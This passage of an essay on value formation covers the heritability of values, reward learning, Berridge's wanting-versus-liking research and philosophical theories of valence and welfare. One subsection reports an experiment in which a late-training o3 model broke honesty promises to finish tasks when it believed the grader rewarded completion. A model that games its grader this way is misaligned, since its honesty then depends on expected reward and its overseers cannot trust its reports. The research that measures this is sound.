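| Weight on the family's starting value | Weight on the person's own reward | Heritability |
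|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 90% |

In this example, everyone learns their values entirely from upbringing and reward, yet genes come to explain most of the differences between them. The real share would be lower, partly because luck matters too. Byrnes points out that identical twins may differ at 39 just because one has a job she hates.

Rising heritability is therefore compatible with shard theory and with the other three accounts. But the reply weakens the claim that innate rewards are crude, because people's rewards have to differ in ways specific enough to lead them to different values. It also requires people to keep revising their values. If ethical values mostly settle by the end of adolescence, as Rigoli's evidence suggests, drift should do little to raise their heritability after that age. Miller would have stronger evidence if genes predicted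 a particular value, such as honesty, even among people with the same general temperament and sensitivity to rewards.

### Whether training makes reward the goal

Turner has argued that training can shape what an artificial agent does without making reward its goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent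 of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The later model's honesty depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward, though the test can't show whether it sought reward as an end or as a means. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model. The variety of training may matter, since more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely in the mathematical model of *Physics of RL*. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Turner's claim holds in that training doesn't always produce a reward-seeker, but the o3 results suggest that continued training can move a model in that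 direction.

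## Whether pain and pleasure have to be felt to form preferences

Nora's guilt at the thought of keeping the £20 could affect her values in two ways. Her brain might register the thought as bad and make her less likely to act on it, whether or not she felt anything. Or she might learn from the unpleasant feeling itself. Reward signals and feelings usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

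Most experiments on preference formation study signals rather than feelings. The temporal-difference rule needs only a number for the reward. Fruit flies came to prefer a probe that switched on their "fox" neurons, and nobody knows whether flies feel anything. If signals are enough to form preferences, a creature without feelings could form the same preferences as one with them, and it would be unclear why pain has to hurt.

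### The theory that feelings set goals

On holiday in Palermo, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty and walked back to the market for more watermelon. The sight of it made him briefly nauseous, but he remembered how good it had been, tried some and found it disgusting. Sickness usually turns people against new tastes rather than familiar ones, and his had turned him against watermelon instead of wine.

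Dickinson and Bernard Balleine tell this story in a chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain* (2010), edited by Kringelbach and Berridge. They find it interesting that Dickinson went looking for watermelon when he already had an aversion to it, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for sugar water that had made them ill.

Dickinson and Balleine explain this with two systems that control behaviour. The first produces reflexes and habits, which respond directly to hunger, thirst and sickness but involve no knowledge of what an action will bring. The second makes goal-directed choices by combining beliefs about an action's result with a value for that result, but it has no direct access to the body's needs. They propose that conscious feeling connects the two. When a rat tastes the sugar water again, it perceives the flavour and feels disgust at the same time, so it gives sugar water a low value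 as a goal.

There is good evidence for the two systems. Coutureau and Killcross trained rats until pressing a lever for food had become a habit. When they temporarily switched off part of the prefrontal cortex, the rats' pressing depended on the food's value again.

Drug experiments support the idea that an animal's reaction to a food sets the food's value as a goal. Balleine and colleagues gave some rats the anti-nausea drug ondansetron when they tasted the sugar water again after their illness. These rats later pressed more for it than rats that had tasted it without the drug. In another experiment, rats that were not hungry ate a tasty food after an injection of midazolam, a sedative that increases rats' liking reactions. They later pressed more for the food than rats that had not eaten it under the drug.

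The drug ondansetron made no difference when the rats received it only before the final test, after they had learned that the sugar water was disgusting. Dickinson and Balleine conclude that once an animal has learned a goal's value, that value no longer depends on feeling. Under Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, by contrast, people partly relive the feeling each time they choose.

None of this shows that the rats had to feel anything. Ondansetron reduces rats' gaping at a disgusting taste, so it could equally weaken an unfelt signal of sickness, and midazolam could strengthen an unfelt signal that food is good. The mice with a dampened orbitofrontal cortex may also have failed to update the value of the sugar water either because they did not feel the pleasure or because an unfelt signal did not get through.

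Dickinson and Balleine accept that evolution could have used an unfelt signal, like the number a factory sensor sends to a computer to report the pressure in a tank. They believe it used feeling instead, but their experiments fit both possibilities. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, show that little of the theory depends on consciousness. They treat emotions as whatever states update the value of goals, whether or not those states are felt, and all the predictions about lever pressing stay the same.

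### Wanting without liking

How much rats want food doesn't always match how much they seem to like it, although one might expect it to if pleasure taught animals what to pursue. Kent Berridge expected the two to match, and in the 1980s he and most of his colleagues accepted Roy Wise's hypothesis that dopamine produces pleasure. As he recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, they tested the hypothesis by watching rats' faces for signs of liking. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer wanted to eat, but they still licked their lips as usual when sugar water touched their tongues. When an electrode stimulated the dopamine system, rats ate much more but showed no more signs of liking.

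Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine makes rewards attractive but is not needed to enjoy them or learn about them. Later experiments have weakened the claim about learning, since stimulating dopamine neurons can make rats learn about a cue they would otherwise ignore. The claim about pleasure has held up better. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want more cocaine, heroin or food, but not how much they say they like them.

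Liking depends on much smaller areas of the brain than wanting does. Berridge calls these areas hedonic hotspots, and each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Injecting opioids or certain other substances into a hotspot can double or triple a rat's liking reactions, but injecting them just outside it often increases only wanting.

Newer drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and in at least about 15 percent of the patients who take them, they cause compulsions to gamble, shop or have sex. The patients don't seem to enjoy these activities any more than before, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose. Conversely, many people with schizophrenia enjoy ice cream as much as anyone while eating it, but make little effort to get such pleasures.

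Wanting can therefore change without a change in pleasure, so people don't always want things in proportion to how much they enjoy them. This doesn't refute Dickinson and Balleine's view that Berridge's "wanting" belongs to the system of cues and habits, while liking sets the value of goals. They also point out that Berridge's theory gives liking no function. If wanting is enough to make an animal eat, the theory doesn't explain why food is also pleasant.

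### Whether liking can be unfelt

Researchers disagree about whether pleasure can exist without being felt. In Kringelbach and Berridge's book, Dickinson and Michel Cabanac say it can't, whereas Berridge thinks the brain can have a liking reaction that the person is unaware of. Joseph LeDoux, who studies fear, regards emotion as a conscious feeling and people's own reports as the best evidence for it, so he now describes rats as detecting threats but not as being afraid. The dispute is partly about words. For preference formation, the important question is whether the same process can have the same effect when nobody feels it.

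*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes two experiments that suggest preferences can form without felt pain or pleasure. In one, people with a cocaine addiction worked for infusions of cocaine and chose them over salt water, even when the dose was too low for them to report any effect. In the other, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces did not change how they rated their mood. But thirsty people who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who had seen neutral faces, and were willing to pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

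These experiments show that a reaction can change people's behaviour without their being able to report it. The participants may still have felt something too weak or brief to affect their mood ratings. The faces changed how much people wanted a drink in front of them, but nobody tested whether they had learned a new value for the drink. Dickinson and Balleine could therefore attribute the result to the system of cues and habits. A better test of their theory would be to change people's reactions to a food without their noticing, then check whether they chose differently when the food was absent.

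*"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Anselme and Robinson, 2015) goes further than these two experiments and argues that both liking and wanting depend on unconscious mechanisms. Conscious pleasure could still have a role of its own, because a feeling with unconscious causes can affect what someone learns.

### Liking as an early estimate

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes a function for liking that would explain why it can differ from wanting. An animal needs food for its nutrients, but digestion is slow, and the animal may do many other things before its gut detects them, which makes it hard to work out which action to repeat. Taste provides an immediate estimate of the meal's nutritional value, which the animal can correct later if it is wrong.

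Dayan's formula adds this estimate, φ, to the prediction error. Leaving out discounting, it is:

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the nutritional reward. The estimate φ rises when the animal tastes something sweet and returns to zero after digestion. Dayan compares liking to a loan that the animal has to pay back. For example, a sweet food with no nutrients might produce an error of +2 at the first taste and −2 when no nutrients arrive.

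Dayan simulated three flavours that differed in sweetness and nutrition. The table shows a simpler version with a learning rate of 0.5 and a single step between tasting and digestion. Each number is the value the animal gives to the sight of a food.

| Food | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, no nutrients (φ = 2, r = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
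| Not sweet, very nutritious (φ = 0, r = 2) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 2 |
| Fairly sweet, fairly nutritious (φ = 1, r = 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |

The animal at first prefers the sweet food without nutrients, but ends up valuing each food by its nutrients alone. Sweetness speeds up learning when it accurately predicts nutrients. Without sweetness, the food in the last row would have a value of 0.25 after two trials instead of 0.75.

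Adding rewards to guide a learner can easily backfire. A simulated cyclist that earned a reward for moving towards its goal, with no penalty for moving away, learned to ride in small circles. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that adding only the change in φ avoids this problem. A cyclist that returns to where it started then loses all the extra reward it gained on the way, so the extra rewards don't change which course of action is best.

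Nobody has yet run the experiment with three flavours, and the evidence is mixed. When an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach, what reaches the gut strongly affects how much the animal goes on to consume, as Dayan's account predicts. But *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* cites studies in which rats would not press a lever for food delivered straight to the stomach, or pressed only enough to get about 30 percent of their normal calories. In one study they learned to press if they also got a taste of saccharin. Dayan's account can explain why a sweet taste helped them learn, but not why rats with enough experience would still value nutrients so little without that taste.

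According to Dayan, discovering that a bland food is nutritious increases an animal's wanting much more than its liking. This also limits Dickinson and Balleine's account, in which animals learn what their goals are worth through liking, because an animal that relied only on its pleasure while eating would undervalue the food. But illness can change liking a great deal, as it did for Dickinson, and the resulting dislike may stop an animal from trying a food again and finding out that it is harmless.

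In this account, liking affects what an animal learns through the number it contributes to the prediction error. The formula does not require the animal to feel the liking.

### Valence as a command or a representation of value

Philosophers have approached the question by asking what makes pleasure good and pain bad for whoever has them. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) compares two answers. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward hold that valence is a command about the experience it belongs to. A pleasant experience includes the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!". Carruthers holds that valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature. He likens this to the impression that one crowd is larger than another, which people and animals can have without counting or having a concept of number.

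Suppose a hiker sees a bear coming towards her. Fear gives her an urge to run, but Barlassina and Hayward, like Carruthers, treat this urge as separate from the unpleasantness of the fear. Barlassina and Hayward think the unpleasantness is an instruction to have less of this experience, by any means. Carruthers thinks it represents the approaching bear as bad.

Carruthers argues that valence, whether innate or learned, is useful in learning and decisions because it carries information about what helps or harms a creature. On the leading theories of how brain states represent things, that is enough for valence to represent value. The prediction errors that drive learning can then be explained as differences between expected and actual value, and treating valence as a command adds nothing to the explanation.

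He also argues that the command theory makes false predictions. If unpleasantness meant "less of me!", people should look away from a gruesome accident, but many can't help looking. Looking makes sense if the unpleasantness represents something bad, because bad things are important to know about. Commands should also involve brain areas that plan actions or maintain goals, but scientists find signals of valence mainly in areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex, ventral striatum and amygdala.

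The argument from the brain is weak, because the brain activity behind a command to have less of an experience need not resemble the activity behind a plan to move. The accident is a better example, but a defender of the command view could reply that curiosity also involves a command, which sometimes overrides the other one.

Barlassina and Hayward's view explains why pain moves people to act. Someone can recognise that a thing is bad and be indifferent to it, but a command is directed at action. In their example, a trainee doctor and an expert look at the same terrible injury. Both see that it is bad, but only the trainee finds it unpleasant, so unpleasantness must be more than representing something as bad. They also argue that a low mood can feel bad without being about anything.

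Carruthers replies that the expert only judges the injury to be bad, whereas the trainee also has the more basic impression of badness. He thinks that everything seems flat to a depressed person, and that this flatness itself seems bad. The reply about moods is plausible. The reply about the doctors works only if there is a basic impression of badness that differs from a judgement, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether there is.

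The separation of liking from wanting makes the command theory harder to defend. Rats without dopamine seemed to like sugar water as much as ever but made no effort to get it. If their liking was a command to have more, they did not act on it. Barlassina and Hayward could say that the rats received the command and could not obey it, but then the command no longer explains why pleasure leads anyone to act.

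### A learner that feels nothing

Carruthers's theory implies that a being that learned from reward exactly as an animal does, but felt nothing, could still have valence. It could represent a burn as bad without feeling pain. Its signals would guide its choices because they tracked what was good or bad for it, and Carruthers accepts that valence can be unconscious.

It is harder to see how this being could have valence on Barlassina and Hayward's theory, because the command "less of me!" refers to an experience, and the being has none. It could have commands about the world, such as "get away from the fire", but these would be no more unpleasant than a thermostat's instruction to a boiler. Dickinson and Balleine's theory implies that the being would need some substitute for feeling to match its goals to its bodily needs. If an unfelt signal did this, the being could learn to prefer water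 when thirsty and to avoid food that had made it ill.

All three theories therefore imply that a being without feelings could have preferences. We could not tell from its choices alone whether it felt anything, or even whether things were going well for it, because a ranking of options does not show whether any of them is good or bad.

### Welfare as feeling, desire or considered judgement

Dickinson has avoided watermelon since Palermo, but he doesn't know whether he would still find it disgusting. Suppose he would now enjoy it. If welfare consists in feeling good, he misses out on a pleasure every summer. If it consists in getting what one wants, he loses nothing, because he doesn't want watermelon. If it depends on considered judgement, whether he loses anything depends on what he would choose if he knew he would enjoy it.

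The best argument that feeling matters to welfare comes from wants that bring no enjoyment. A Parkinson's patient whose medicine makes her gamble may get what she wants every night at the casino. But it is hard to believe that each bet makes her better off if she doesn't enjoy it or anything it leads to. Feeling also explains why the welfare of animals matters even if they never reflect on their lives. Paul and Mendl call the capacity to suffer a prerequisite for any concern about an animal's welfare. On this view, a preference no longer connected to feeling is at most a rough guide to what is good for someone.

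The best argument that desires matter in themselves is that people care about more than their own experiences. A mother wants her son to be safe, and a convincing lie that he is safe would make her feel the same without giving her what she wanted. She may have come to love him partly through the pleasure of holding him as a baby, but that doesn't mean the pleasure is what she now cares about. A desire can matter for its own sake after the feeling that formed it has faded, just as someone who learned arithmetic to please a teacher still knows it after the teacher has gone.

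The gambler has desires too, but considered judgement can separate her case from the mother's. On reflection, the gambler might want to be rid of her urge, while the mother would stand by her love for her son. The distinction has some basis in psychology. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* separates urges triggered by cues from desires based on memories and expectations, and describes addiction as a case in which the two can conflict. The best argument for considered judgement is that relying on it lets us respect what people care about without treating every urge as equally important.

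But judgement also depends on what someone has learned, which can be out of date. Before he tasted watermelon again, Dickinson could have reflected for hours and still concluded that he wanted it. Asking people to explain their feelings can also make them less accurate about those feelings. A defender of considered judgement should therefore require experience as well as reflection, so someone would have to try watermelon to know whether it would be good for him.

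The three answers differ most over a being that learns from reward but feels nothing. If welfare is feeling, that being has no welfare, and frustrating its preferences does it no harm. If welfare is the satisfaction of desire, it can be worse off whenever it fails to get what it prefers, and the same may be true of a very simple learning machine. Someone who finds that absurd could still hold that welfare is the satisfaction of desire, but count only the desires of conscious beings.
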